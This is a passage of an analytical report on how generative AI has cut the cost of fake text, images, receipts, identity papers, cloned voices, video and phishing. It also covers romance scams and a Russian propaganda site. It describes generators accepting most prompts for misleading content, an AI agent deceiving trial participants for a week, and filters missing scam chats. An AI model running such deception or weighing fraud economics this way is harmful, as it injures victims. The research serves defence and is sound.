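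That check has limits. The documents averaged about 750 words, and a 30-word post contains much less evidence. When a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose, the leading models detected the AI's part only 77% to 81% of the time. Propaganda falls into this group when people write their own arguments and use AI to fix the English.

### Pictures

Making a convincing fake photograph once took skill with editing software or a staged scene. The alternative was to put a false caption on a genuine photograph, which takes almost no effort and still works. Image generators have made inventing a picture almost as easy, because anybody who can describe a scene can now have a picture of it. Refusals don't seem to have been much of an obstacle. Williams and colleagues cite a test by the firm Logically in which three image generators accepted more than 85% of prompts for misleading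 political images, including British ones about crime, immigration and unrest.

Casual viewers are poor at recognising AI-generated images. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* cites a 2025 Microsoft study in which participants identified them correctly only 62% of the time. Models can also keep one face consistent across many pictures from a few reference photographs. Inconsistent faces used to be a common weakness in pictures of invented people.

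The operator still has to notice when a picture contradicts its story, for example because the police are wearing another country's uniform. Investigators can also look for other people's photographs of the same event. A real explosion in a city centre leaves dozens of pictures from different angles, so to pass this check, someone faking one would have to generate many pictures that are consistent with each other.

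### Receipts, forged papers and supposed leaks

Receipts are among the weakest documents people rely on. PYMNTS notes in *AI-Generated Fake Receipts Now Make Up 71% of Expense Fraud* (2026) that a good fake used to require photo-editing skills or a paid online service, and that a free image generator can now produce one in under a minute.

The measurements come mainly from AppZen, which sells software for checking expense claims. In March 2025 none of the fraudulent documents it flagged were AI-generated. By September the share was about 14%, according to a *Financial Times* report relayed by ICAEW (2025), a British accountants' institute. By mid-May 2026 it was 70.8%, based on 1,471 AI-generated receipts that 745 employees at 174 companies submitted to claim a total of $148,143.

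This is good evidence that fraudulent employees changed their tools quickly, but weaker evidence that fraud increased. People who once used templates may have switched to AI, and AppZen may have become better at recognising AI images. The headline's "71% of expense fraud" is also too strong. The figure counts fake documents caught by one vendor, and the AI fakes are for smaller amounts, averaging about $100 against $182 for those made from templates. By value, the AI share is nearer 57%.

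AppZen's co-founder told Treasury News Network, in *Fake Receipts Taken over by Generative AI*, that fakes are still an extremely small percentage of receipts. But four in ten US employees surveyed for Emburse, another expense software company, admitted to having made a fake receipt with AI. Both claims could be true if most of these employees did it only once, or if the software misses most fakes.

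Many fake receipts probably never had to convince a person. Companies often approve small claims automatically, and one employee in AppZen's data submitted 45 fakes averaging just under $50. A fake receipt in a claim approved automatically only has to pass the software's checks. A company that compares each receipt with its card records can catch even a visually perfect fake, because the purchase is missing from the bank's data.

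Cheap fake identity documents were on sale early, although they ought to be harder to fake. The website OnlyFake sold images of fake passports and driving licences for roughly $15 each, according to *From Forgeries to Foundation Models* (Das, Kumar C and Ramachandra, 2026). Its creator has pleaded guilty to selling more than 10,000 of them, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York (*Creator Of “OnlyFake” Charged And Pleads Guilty*).

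It is unclear how much of that low price was due to AI. Das and colleagues call the documents AI-generated, and OnlyFake advertised "neural networks". Vinogradov (2026), in *Can Generative Models Actually Forge Realistic Identity Documents?*, suspects that the site mostly filled in stored templates, with AI perhaps supplying portraits and signatures. Images from VerifTools, a similar site, carry traces of ordinary editing software. If Vinogradov is right, the $15 price is due more to an old economy of scale than to AI, because a skilled forger can make a template once and sell thousands of fakes from it.

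Vinogradov also tried public image generators and inspected the results as a document examiner would. They looked plausible at a glance but did not reproduce the printing methods and security features of real documents. This was a qualitative judgement on a few examples. Das and colleagues tested nine publicly available detectors on 560 images of AI-edited fake cards and 136 images of genuine ones. At their normal settings, the detectors accepted between 24% and 37% of the fakes. At settings strict enough to accept only 1% of fakes, every detector rejected more than 70% of the genuine cards.

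If a $15 fake passed as often as these cards, each acceptance would cost the buyer $40 to $62, excluding other expenses. A bank's own system should catch more fakes, since Das and colleagues note that detectors trained on companies' large private collections have clearly outperformed those trained on public data. Passports also often carry a chip that a picture can't imitate, though many remote checks never read it.

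In 200 attempts at editing text on identity documents, the AI reproduced the lettering correctly in 98% of English fields, 12% of Chinese ones and 6% of Bengali ones, so a forger working in Bengali still needs someone who can do the lettering by hand.

The threshold also depends on what the document is for. Das and colleagues mention the North Korean hacking group Kimsuky, which reportedly used AI to forge South Korean military identity cards and attached them to deceptive emails aimed at defence workers. Those cards only had to convince someone reading an email, who would not inspect a physical card.

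Fu, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Natural Images*, found that detectors built for photographs did worse on AI-generated invoices, certificates and medical records, with a standard accuracy score falling by more than 7% on average. Training the detectors on documents closed only part of the gap.

Researchers have studied supposed leaks much less, even though OpenAI has reported a Russian operation that used ChatGPT to fake some. A leaked memo has no chip or card record to check it against, but its supposed author can deny writing it, and colleagues know the office's habits. Although anyone can now easily make a memo that looks right, making it agree with everything else the office wrote that month takes knowledge the forger may not have.

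### Voices

Imitating a particular person's voice used to take a gifted mimic or a great deal of recorded speech. By 2019, software was good enough for fraudsters to obtain $243,000 by imitating a chief executive, a case Vinogradov recounts. VALL-E, a speech model from Microsoft, could later copy a person's voice from as little as three seconds of recorded speech.

In the largest listening experiment to date, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026), 1,768 people played an online game in which they judged 35,532 clips, about half of them fake. They recognised 71.2% of the fakes, slightly fewer than the 72.9% in a similar game in 2021. But they recognised only 64.1% of the genuine clips, down from 72.7%. Müller and Choong conclude that people have become more suspicious of every recording. That seems plausible, although some of the genuine clips came from collections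 published after 2021 and may have been harder to judge.

The fakes also changed while the average stayed stable. Listeners caught about 75% of clips from older kinds of system but only 61.3% of those from commercial services, which are the easiest for a fraudster to use. The study's own detection software did far better, with an overall accuracy of 94.5%.

These figures look better for listeners than those from the study that Bengio and colleagues cite, in which people took a clone for the real speaker 80% of the time, but the tasks differed. Players of the game knew that many clips were fake and listened for signs of a machine, while the other study asked about the speaker's identity. A frightened parent on the phone is closer to the second situation, and has less time. Earlier research also found lower accuracy than the game did. Müller and Choong cite a 2024 meta-analysis of 56 studies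 with 86,155 participants, which found accuracy of 55.5% across all media and 62% for audio. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) describes human detection as often not much better than chance.

Synthetic speech can also fool the systems that banks and other organisations use to verify customers by voice. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* reports error rates of up to 23% for voice verification systems tested on high-quality synthetic speech. Even at that rate, the systems would reject most fakes, but a criminal who can try many accounts needs only some attempts to succeed.

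Producing a convincing voice is now the easy part of a fraudulent call. A person or system still has to choose the victim, find out which relative or manager the victim would obey, and keep up a conversation that may go in an unexpected direction.

### Video and the Arup call

Making a fake news clip used to require actors, a location and a camera crew, or visual-effects specialists to alter real footage. In September 2025 OpenAI released Sora 2, which makes videos from written descriptions, as a free app. Working for NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, Rubinson and Chomnalez (*OpenAI's Sora*, 2025) asked it for videos of 20 false claims. It produced realistic videos for 16 of them, including some made to look like news reports. Five of the 20 claims had originated in Russian disinformation operations.

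NewsGuard's test used only twenty prompts, and NewsGuard, rather than an audience, judged what was "realistic". The test does show that refusals were a weak barrier in October 2025. The Anti-Defamation League, which campaigns against antisemitism, had similar results with a different kind of content. Its analysts got antisemitic or extremist clips in at least 40% of their tests of four video tools, as Ynetnews reported in *AI video generators easily create antisemitic, hateful content despite safeguards, study shows*.

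There is less evidence on whether people can detect fake video than on whether they can detect fake voices. In *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026), 24 participants watched clips and judged whether the speaker was the person named. They were right 80.8% of the time but accepted more than a quarter of the fakes as genuine. The sample is small, so this is only a rough indication, and the participants were looking for fakes, which few people do while scrolling.

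Viewers who ask a chatbot whether a video is real may be no better off. In *AI Fools Itself*, Chomnalez and Marchl (2026) showed three leading chatbots Sora videos without watermarks, and the chatbots failed to recognise them as AI-generated 78% to 95% of the time. That was in January, and newer models may do better.

The $25 million Arup fraud came before any of these tests. A fake chief financial officer on a video call deceived a finance worker. Most reports call it a deepfake fraud, which emphasises the one part that has since become cheap to produce. The thieves also had to know who at Arup could release that much money and whose instructions that person would follow. They needed a pretext for the call that would hold up to a few questions, and bank accounts through which they could receive the money and move it on before anyone noticed.

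The thieves' costs are not public. If, for illustration, the video cost $5,000 and everything else cost $45,000, free video would have cut the cost of the fraud by a tenth.

A gang that could never have obtained a convincing fake of an executive can now get one, but it still has to do the other $45,000 of work. Nobody knows how often such attempts fail, because the news doesn't cover calls where the finance worker hangs up. One success, however large, is not enough to work out the cost per successful deception.

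### The work around the item

Labour has fallen most where an operator can make a fabrication in private, retry until it looks right, and send it to people who will judge it in isolation. Conversation doesn't allow private retries, because each reply has to work the first time.

Written conversation has become cheap. The chatbot that Chen and colleagues tested held whole political discussions for about five cents each, and experiments on phishing and scams have begun to measure how valuable this is to criminals. A live video call is harder to fake. Someone impersonating a manager has to look and sound right while answering questions that the real manager could answer, about last week's meeting or a shared client, and a more realistic face does not help with those answers.

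Agents, which are AI systems that can browse, use software and carry out a series of steps, could take over some of the research. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* describes how one system can now study a target and write the tailored message, but it adds that such targeting still often depends on people to identify victims, gather context and run the campaign. Most of the evidence that agents have changed this comes from what they can do in other jobs, such as programming, rather than from measured frauds.

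When a forgery needs many consistent documents, better models help more than their scores on single documents would suggest, because an improvement too small to notice in one document compounds across the set. A fake company might need 50 invoices, letters and emails, where one visible contradiction would expose them all. If each document has a 95% chance of being free of slips, and the slips are independent, the full set is clean only 8% of the time. At 99% per document, it is clean 61% of the time, and at 99.9%, 95% of the time.

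Models can now also process more than a million tokens of earlier material at once, so they can check a new document against the old ones. *A guide to fighting AI-fueled AP/AR fraud*, in the Journal of Accountancy, warns that a language model can produce a long paper trail for a "ghost vendor", a supplier that exists only on paper. This warning from practitioners is plausible, but the guide gives no measurements to support it.

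A set of items can also be too similar to be convincing. In the DisElect experiments, models that produced more similar outputs tended to pass as human less often, especially on the London elections. Fifty supposed residents must give the same date for the vote but each sound like a different person.

Local knowledge was the models' weak point in 2024, but those models had to answer from memory. An agent that can search the web can look up the name of a polling station or the local bus route, so the gap has probably narrowed. Even with the right facts, it may still produce something a resident would find odd, and the failures in Chinese and Bengali lettering suggest that models help less in some languages than in others.

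The work of establishing a believable origin has been the hardest to reduce. Language models can write biographies, comments and replies for invented people, and *Large Language Models in Misinformation Ecosystems* (Wei, Hu and colleagues, 2026) surveys studies in which AI agents coordinate posts and comments over many rounds. Those studies are mostly simulations, in which nobody has to obtain an account or keep it from being banned. On a real platform, an agent can write ten years' worth of posts in an afternoon, but the platform still has a record showing that the account is only a week old.

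For every type of fabrication, AI has made it easy to fake what people judge by how it looks or sounds, but it has done little to help forgers fake sources they don't control. A bank has a record of whether a purchase took place, a passport's issuer controls the data on its chip, and the real chief financial officer can answer the phone. A fabrication therefore still takes a lot of work to the extent that its audience checks such sources.

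### The types compared

Documents take two rows below, because receipts and identity papers face such different checks.

| Type | Before generative AI | In 2026 | Human work that remains | Audiences it passes with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | Writers fluent in the audience's language | A prompt and a fraction of a cent for a short post | Checking drafts and local details; giving the author a history | Most ordinary readers; seldom software that examines long, wholly AI-written texts |
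| Images | Editing skill, a staged scene, or a real photograph with a false caption | A written description | Spotting contradictions with the story; supplying other evidence of the event | Many casual viewers; seldom investigators who compare other photographs |
| Receipts | Editing skill or a paid template service | Under a minute with a free tool | Making the claim fit other records | Automatic approval of small claims; not a comparison with card records |
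| Identity papers | A skilled forger, or a template made by one | About $15 from an illegal service, possibly with little AI | Lettering in many non-Latin scripts; physical security features | Some remote checks; not a chip reader or, usually, a trained examiner |
| Voice | A mimic or long recordings | A few seconds of recorded speech | Research on the victim; handling unexpected questions | Many listeners, especially those not expecting a fake; some voice verification systems |
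| Video | Actors and a crew, or effects specialists | A written description, sometimes in a free app | Staging, live conversation and supporting evidence | Some viewers even when they are looking for fakes; one finance worker at Arup; not someone who calls the real person back |

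## What do experiments show about labour saved and money gained?

To find out how much AI saves a fraudster or a propagandist, an experiment has to compare the same task done with AI and without it. The difference between the two groups is called the uplift. The group without AI needs the best tools it would otherwise have used, such as templates, search engines and translation software, or AI will look more useful than it is. Most experiments on deception have been about phishing, and they are much better at measuring whether a message works than how much labour went into it.

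### What an uplift study has to compare

A good template comes from biology, where people worry that AI could help amateurs make weapons. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices difficult biology problems. Some could use several language models, and others had only the rest of the internet. Novices with the models were 4.16 times as accurate as those without. They also beat experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets the experts had attempted. But the models often scored higher alone than when novices used them.

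A similar study of fraud would need at least four groups: amateurs without AI, amateurs with it, experts without it, and AI on its own. It would record how many hours each group spent and how many people each deceived.

Keeping a control group away from AI is hard. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting safety tests, notes that search engines now include AI and that participants can consult a chatbot after hours. It adds that incentives may change performance dramatically, and a fraudster has more at stake than a volunteer. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns against measuring outcomes that are easy to score but differ from the outcome of interest. In phishing experiments, clicks are easy to count, but most may never cost anyone money.

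Researchers disagree about how formal these studies should be. The guidelines hold new causal claims to a stricter threshold of statistical significance than usual, 0.005. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) argues that formal hypothesis tests make little sense for uplift studies and that researchers should instead describe in detail how AI changes the work. Such descriptions may be more useful for forecasting costs. Musser had to take the review speed-up from studies of programmers because nobody had timed propagandists.

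No published trial appears to have randomly assigned people to carry out disinformation tasks with or without AI. In *Sword and Shield* (2025), participants playing "Disinformers" used a chatbot to write false content and plan their strategy, which shows what people use it for but not how much work it saves them. *Identifying a Level-up Pathway for AI-assisted Counterspeech through Elaboration* (2026) used the design such a trial would need, but for the opposite task of counterspeech. It randomly assigned people writing replies to online posts to one of three kinds of AI help or to none.

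*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026), a randomised study of ordinary writing, gives some reason for caution about labour savings. People with an AI assistant spent only slightly less time writing than people without one, probably because the study rewarded good or original work and participants had to read, judge and revise what the AI produced. A propagandist with a quota of 200 comments a shift has less reason to be careful, so the saving could be much larger.

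### An experiment on 101 people

In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns*, Heiding, Lermen and colleagues (2024) tested two of those four arrangements, experts without AI and AI on its own. They recruited 101 people through flyers and mailing lists at universities, offering a $5 gift card or donation. The volunteers gave their affiliation and field, and expected to receive targeted marketing emails. The researchers divided them at random into four groups, sent each person an email and recorded who clicked the link.

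- The control group received an ordinary spam email, which the researchers had toned down until email programs stopped blocking it.
- Another group received an email by human experts, offering places on interdisciplinary research projects. Everybody in the group got the same offer.
- For the automated group, an AI tool searched the web for each person, compiled a profile and wrote an email about that person's own work.
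- For the last group, the same tool did the work, but a person checked the result and could change it.

The click rates were 12% for the spam sent to the control group, 54% for the experts' email, 54% for the automated emails and 56% for the automated emails with human edits. Three people clicked in the control group, and 13 or 14 did in each of the others. Only 60 of the 101 participants showed any sign of activity, so some probably never opened the email, and the click rates among people who did would be higher.

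AI clearly beat the spam. It is much less certain that AI performed "on par" with experts, because with about 25 people in each group, the true difference could be as much as 28 percentage points either way.

The experts' email was also not the best a person could do. An earlier study, *Devising and Detecting Phishing* (2023), tested some of the same methods. According to *AI Will Increase the Quantity—and Quality—of Phishing Scams*, GPT-4's emails got clicks from 37% of recipients in that test, against 74% for emails made by a human method. By 2024 both rates were 54%, so at least half of the gap closed because the human emails did worse.

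To measure the time saved, Heiding and colleagues did the AI tool's job by hand for four targets. They spent an average of 23 minutes and 27 seconds on research and 10 minutes and 10 seconds on writing, or about 34 minutes per target. Reviewing and correcting the AI's work took 2 minutes and 41 seconds, a saving of 92%. The fully automated process needed no human time and cost about four cents per email.

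However, the 34 minutes and the experts' 54% describe different emails. The experts did not research their recipients one by one, so the experiment did not measure how many people would have clicked on an email that somebody had spent 34 minutes tailoring to them. The volunteers had also already supplied their affiliation and field, which made the AI tool's research easier. With those details, the tool produced an accurate and useful profile for 88% of them and researched the wrong person for 4%.

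Human review seems to have been a poor use of time. The reviewer changed the text of 48% of the emails, but three-quarters of those changes were minor, such as replacing a word or two. The click rate was two percentage points higher than without review, a difference that could easily be chance in groups this small. At the average US wage, the review cost about $1.55 per email, nearly 40 times as much as the AI.

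### Where the fiftyfold profit comes from

Heiding and colleagues also estimated how much each method would earn, and concluded that AI makes phishing up to 50 times more profitable. Their model can be written as

profit per hour = (*p* × *q* × *m* − *c*) ÷ *t* − *w*

where *p* is the chance that the recipient clicks, *q* the chance that a click leads to a payment, *m* the size of the payment, *c* the cost of generating and sending the email, *t* the hours of human work per email and *w* the wage the fraudster could earn in an ordinary job. (In this formula *p* is not the usable rate.)

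The payment is $136, from an industry estimate. There was no credible figure from fraud for *q*, so the analysis uses the rates at which legitimate marketing turns clicks into sales, with 2.35% as the middle case and 0.6% and 7.9% as the extremes. The wage is $34.55 in the United States or $5.47 in Russia.

In the middle case, an automated email brings in 0.538 × 0.0235 × $136, or $1.72. The AI and the sending cost five cents, which leaves $1.67. In the model, each email takes one minute of human time, so an hour of work yields about $100, or $66 more than the US wage.

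The table gives these results for all four methods, with corrections that I explain below it.

| Email | Time charged per email | Published profit per hour | Recalculated profit per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic spam | 15 min | −$33 | $1, if 25 recipients share the writing time |
| Human expert | 30 min | −$31 | $52, if 25 recipients share the writing time |
| Automated | 1 min | $66 | $66 |
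| AI with human edits | 4 min 24 s | $7 | −$11 at the time charged; $4 at 2 min 41 s |

The largest correction is to the experts' time. They wrote one email for about 25 people, but the model counts 30 minutes for each recipient, or more than 12 hours for that email. If the group shares one half-hour, the experts go from losing $31 an hour to making about $52. With 30 recipients, they would earn more than the automated tool. The model has the same problem with the spam email, although *Devising and Detecting Phishing* had treated the cost of sending one generic email to all 112 recipients as negligible.

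The figures for AI with human edits are inconsistent too. The review time is 2 minutes and 41 seconds in the text but 4 minutes and 24 seconds in the profit table. The published profits match neither and imply about two and a half minutes. At US wages, the method is profitable at the shorter times but loses money at the longest.

The claim of a fiftyfold gain seems to come from the most favourable case, with Russian wages and the highest conversion rate, where the model gives a profit of $339 an hour for automation and $6 for experts. Each email earns nearly the same amount under both methods. Almost all of the difference arises because the model counts one minute of work per automated email and 30 per expert email, and subtracting the wage then enlarges the ratio. If the half-hour is spread across the experts' 25 recipients, the experts earn about $285 an hour and automation earns only about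 a fifth more. The minute charged for automation is also an assumption, since the automated process is supposed to need no human time. Halving it would raise the middle-case profit from $66 to $166 an hour.

AI still has an advantage when the recipients have little in common. The same offer of a research job can go to a whole class of students, but it wouldn't suit a list of nurses, builders and accountants. At US wages and the middle conversion rate, an expert breaks even when each email can be sent to about ten people. Below that number the expert loses money, while the AI tool can write a different email for everyone at the same price.

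The tool itself is a fixed cost, which Heiding and colleagues put at 260 hours of an engineer's time, or $16,120. At Russian wages, an operator would have to email 10,213 people to recover the cost in the middle case, 2,859 with the highest conversion rate and 54,123 with the lowest. Building such a tool has probably become quicker since 2024.

More seriously, Heiding and colleagues leave out the labour of turning a click into money, as they acknowledge. In the middle case a click is worth 2.35% of $136, or $3.20. That pays for about five and a half minutes of work at the US wage, or 35 minutes at the Russian one. A fraudster who spends longer than that on each person who clicks will lose money even if the emails are free.

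### What an AI filter does to the profit

The same study tested whether language models could recognise phishing emails. The researchers gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet 363 phishing emails and 18 legitimate ones and asked how suspicious each was. It caught 97.25% of the phishing emails and flagged none of the legitimate ones.

Judging by the detection rates for each category, the ten emails it missed were all ordinary phishing from online databases. It caught all nine emails written by human experts and all 301 written by AI. The detection rate for AI emails matters to the profit calculation because a filter would have to stop about 97% of the automated emails to push their expected revenue below the five cents they cost.

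The test provides weaker evidence about false alarms because it included only 18 legitimate emails. A perfect score on so few is compatible with a true error rate as high as 15%, and no company could use a filter that discarded one genuine email in seven. Most of the AI emails also came from one prompt template and addressed invented people, so they may have been easier to recognise than those in a more varied campaign. GPT-4o did much worse on the same emails.

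### Larger trials

*Evaluating large language models' ability to automate spear phishing* (Heiding, Lermen and colleagues, 2026) is the journal version of the experiment, with the same click rates and the same claim about profit. *SoK*, a survey of the field by Chen, Wu and colleagues (2025), cites "industry reports" that AI phishing operations get click rates of up to 54%, compared with roughly 12% for traditional campaigns. Those figures almost certainly come from the same experiment, which had 101 participants.

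The best newer test, *A Large-Scale Study of Personalized Phishing using Large Language Models* (Czybik, Kouam and colleagues, 2026), is much larger. It sent emails to 7,741 people as part of a university's phishing awareness training. Given only an email address, the software searched the web, wrote a profile and composed a message. Generic emails got clicks from 3.9% of recipients, whether a person or an AI had written them. The rate was 10.0% for emails personalised by AI and 24.2% for emails personalised by hand.

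So AI did not match people here. One reason may be that Czybik and colleagues chose to model an attacker of modest ability, who runs open models on private equipment and reads only the top five search results. They call their result a conservative lower bound. Heiding's tool used stronger models and was compared with people who sent everyone the same email. Click rates in Czybik's study were also lower for every type of email, perhaps because the recipients had not signed up to receive anything.

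Czybik and colleagues put the cost of personalisation at about three cents an email, though their budget of $150 for the 3,310 people with public information online comes to closer to 4.5 cents each. The next table combines their click rates with two of Heiding's estimates: one cent to send an email, and 34 minutes to research and write one by hand, with that time valued at the Russian wage.

| Email | Click rate | Cost per email | Cost per click |
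|---|---|---|---|
| Generic | 3.9% | $0.01 | $0.26 |
| Personalised by AI | 10.0% | $0.04 | $0.40 |
| Personalised by a person | 24.2% | $3.08 | $12.71 |

Generic phishing remains the cheapest way to get a click. AI personalisation is still worthwhile because it gets more clicks from the same list of people, and each extra click costs about 49 cents, well below the $3.20 a click is worth in Heiding's middle case.

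Paying a person to write the email gets 14 more clicks per 100 recipients than using the AI version, at about $21 for each extra click. An extra click is not worth that much to a fraudster hoping for $136 from one victim in 40, but it is to a gang trying to get into a company's payment system, where one click could be worth thousands of dollars. At US wages, each extra click would cost more than six times as much.

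Other field trials tested AI-written emails that were the same for every recipient. *Assessing Spear-Phishing Website Generation in Large Language Model Coding Agents* (2026) cites a study of about 9,000 people at a large university, in which AI-written emails that appeared to come from inside the university did as well as ones written by communications professionals. Czybik and colleagues describe another study, by Weinz and others, that covered 36,699 people and found click rates above 30% for AI emails, particularly in smaller companies. Reported click rates for AI phishing range from under 4% to over 50%. They depend so much on the recipients and the pretext that only a comparison within one study can show what AI contributes.

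### How much does a personal detail help?

Since AI makes it easy to add details, it matters how much more convincing each detail makes a fabrication. In *Engineered Persuasion*, Francia, Hansen and colleagues (2026) asked 180 working adults in the United States for their job title, their duties, a colleague's first name and a shared project. GPT-4o then wrote each person eight phishing emails, using more of this information in some than in others. The participants knew the emails were fake and rated how convincing each one was from 0 to 100.

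Each added level of detail raised the rating by 2.4 points, so an email that mentioned the recipient's colleague and project scored only about seven points higher than one that mentioned only the workplace. The odds that people would say they'd click rose by 28% per level, so they roughly doubled over the three steps. The survey didn't measure actual clicks, but the answers suggest that adding detail brings a steady, modest gain.

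Participants became suspicious when an email got something wrong, was vague, or used a channel their workplace wouldn't use for such a request. They had supplied the facts themselves, so an attacker relying on web searches would make more of these mistakes. A wrong detail can reduce an attacker's profits even if adding it costs a fraction of a cent.

The price of writing a phishing email was negligible even before these trials. Hazell's *Spear Phishing With Large Language Models* (2023) puts it at less than a cent with GPT-3.5 and a few cents with GPT-4. In *SpearBot* (2024), where one model criticises each email and another revises it, the cost was 13 to 15 cents per email. *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (Pourabbas Vafa, Saha Roy and Nilizadeh, 2026) gives 0.2 to 0.4 cents, although its own token counts and prices imply 1.2 cents for GPT-4. These figures don't show a trend, since some include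 research and others only the writing, and the models in the 2026 paper date from 2024 or earlier.

Pourabbas Vafa and colleagues also had 70 people rate emails for suspiciousness on a five-point scale. AI emails based on strangers' Instagram posts scored 2.75, real phishing emails scored 4.44, and genuine office emails scored 3.11. But the office emails came from the archives of the energy company Enron, and may well have looked odd to readers who knew nothing about the work.

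### A week of conversation

Phishing experiments end when the target clicks a link, but many frauds need weeks of conversation. In a romance-baiting scam, a stranger befriends or courts the victim by text and eventually steers them towards a fake cryptocurrency investment. Criminal syndicates run these scams from guarded compounds in Southeast Asia, where many workers are victims of trafficking.

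Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues interviewed 145 scam insiders between 2022 and 2025 for *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025). Of these, 115 were low-level scammers, most of them trafficking survivors, and 30 were more senior or specialised, such as team leaders, money launderers and AI specialists. In one division in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% found targets and built trust with them, working from scripts. The other 13% managed the operation, took the victims' money, laundered it and ran the technology.

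The paper's summary describes this as 87% of "scam labor", but the figure comes from a single division and measures how much work AI might take over. The researchers asked 34 insiders about AI from late 2024 onwards, and all of them described using ChatGPT every day, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None reported AI running the whole trust-building stage.

To test whether it could, the researchers ran a blinded trial. For seven days, each participant texted with two partners for at least 15 minutes a day, believing both were human. One was a trained university staff member, and the other was an AI agent built mainly on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Both followed an agenda drawn from scammers' playbooks. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app.

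Of the 22 people who finished, 46% did what the AI asked and 18% did what the human asked. They also gave the AI higher scores for trust, and one described it as "a very good listener".

Ten people installed the app the AI recommended and four installed the human's, which is too few to say how large the AI's advantage is. The apps also differed. The AI recommended a productivity app and the human a puzzle game, and some participants may have had more use for one of them. The human partners had six hours of training, whereas real scammers have months of practice and face violence if they miss their quotas. The trial therefore compares AI with a novice rather than with the best existing alternative. Installing a free app is also a much smaller step than handing over savings.

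The experiment is still strong evidence that an AI can keep up a false identity for a week, the most labour-intensive part of the job. Participants sent the AI 70% to 80% of all their messages. Some had doubts, but nearly all of those accepted the AI's excuses. When the researchers later revealed that one partner was an AI, 20 of the 22 participants correctly identified which one.

Content filters did not make romance scams more expensive to run. The researchers ran tools from Meta, OpenAI and Google on 250 simulated romance-baiting conversations, and the tools correctly identified none of them. Meta's filter had caught 97.6% of simulated tax scams, which contain threats and demands, but the early weeks of a romance scam consist of friendly messages.

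### What is saved when the workers are captives?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that cost was the main barrier to full automation, because trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for AI by the token. In Musser's model, AI saves money by reducing writers' wages, so an operator who pays almost no wages would save very little.

A compound's other labour costs include traffickers, guards, food, dormitories and protection from local authorities. It recovers some of this money by charging its captives inflated prices, and one insider described a bill for "breathing seaside air". The marginal cost of a message is low for the gang because the workers bear most of the burden, which no estimate of the scam's profits includes.

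The insiders' comparison may already be out of date. Suppose that an AI sends a victim 40 messages a day for a week and rereads 5,000 tokens of instructions and earlier conversation before each one. At current prices, those 1.4 million tokens of input would cost about $11.50 with GPT-6.2 Astra and 14 cents with GPT-6 Luna. Replacing a worker who handles 30 conversations at once would therefore cost about $350 a week with the best model, or about $4 with the cheap one, which is less than any gang could spend to feed and guard a person. It is unknown whether the cheap model would be good enough, but the models in the 2025 trial were well behind today's.

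Falling costs do not necessarily lead a gang to release its captive workers. Some compounds had begun to test software that lets one worker carry on more conversations at once, which raises the number of victims per captive. AI also lets a Chinese-speaking worker write in Arabic or Portuguese, and an operation with fewer people in one place has less to fear from a raid. A gang can gain revenue in these ways without cutting its labour costs.

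### Why an unconvincing lure can pay

Romance-baiting gangs already avoid long conversations with unpromising targets. Their workers ask early on about a target's job, family and investing experience, and drop anyone who has little money, replies rarely or keeps expressing doubts. The absurd emails that Herley studied do this sorting without taking up workers' time, but that is an advantage only while conversation is expensive.

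In an invented example, each victim pays $2,000. An absurd lure gets 50 replies, and 4 of those people would pay. A plausible lure gets 1,000 replies, and 5 would pay.

| Who handles the replies | Profit with the absurd lure | Profit with the plausible lure |
|---|---|---|
| A person, at $20 per reply | $7,000 | −$10,000 |
| AI, at $0.50 per reply | $7,975 | $9,500 |
| AI, then a person at $50 for one reply in ten | $7,725 | $4,500 |

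Using a plausible lure is ruinous for a scammer who relies on human labour. When AI handles all the conversations, the plausible lure becomes the better choice, and scammers no longer have a reason to make their messages obviously fraudulent. The number of people in conversation with scammers rises twentyfold, but the number of victims rises only from four to five, so a forecast that counted scam messages would greatly overstate the increase in harm. Volunteers who lead scammers on to waste their time would also achieve less, because they would use up 50 cents' worth of tokens instead of an afternoon of somebody's work.

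The last row is closer to how the compounds operate. All the insiders described senior specialists taking over to extract the money, because that stage requires improvisation and one mistake can waste weeks of work. If AI passes these specialists too many people who will never pay, the absurd lure is again more profitable. To benefit from a plausible lure, the gang needs an AI that can tell which of the thousand people it has befriended will eventually pay.

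## What happened when real campaigns adopted AI?

On 20 September 2023 a news site called DCWeekly.org began using a language model to rewrite the stories it took from other outlets. The site claimed to be American, but it belonged to a Russian influence operation and its journalists were invented. It had previously copied stories word for word, mostly from the right-wing site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT, and replaced the source's name with its own. The operators evidently didn't proofread the rewritten stories. One article from the first day included a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it and that its views were not necessarily those of Fox News.

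Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025), in *Generative propaganda*, studied how AI affected a working propaganda site, DCWeekly, by comparing articles from before and after its switch to AI in September 2023. They used the 22,889 articles that the site published between April and November 2023, taken from a nearly complete archive they downloaded before the BBC and Clemson University exposed the site in December. If nothing else changed in September, the differences are due to AI.

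### Before and after the switch

The site published 2.4 times as many articles a day with AI. Output had dropped sharply in the two months before the switch, so Wack and colleagues used the busier months before that as their baseline, which avoids inflating the estimate. Their totals imply about 65 to 80 articles a day in those months and 160 to 195 a day with AI. At the higher rate, checking each article for six minutes would have taken one person at least 16 hours a day, so it is not surprising that the model's notes were published.

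To measure the range of topics, Wack and colleagues estimated how much of each article concerned each of 28 topics and calculated the entropy of the mix:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ

where *p*ᵢ is the share of the article that concerns topic *i*. An article on a single topic has an entropy of zero, and the figure rises as an article covers more topics more evenly. The average went from 0.29 to 0.45, and it also rose with every other number of topics they tried, from 4 to 48. If the logarithms are natural, this is like going from 1.3 equally covered topics per article to 1.6.

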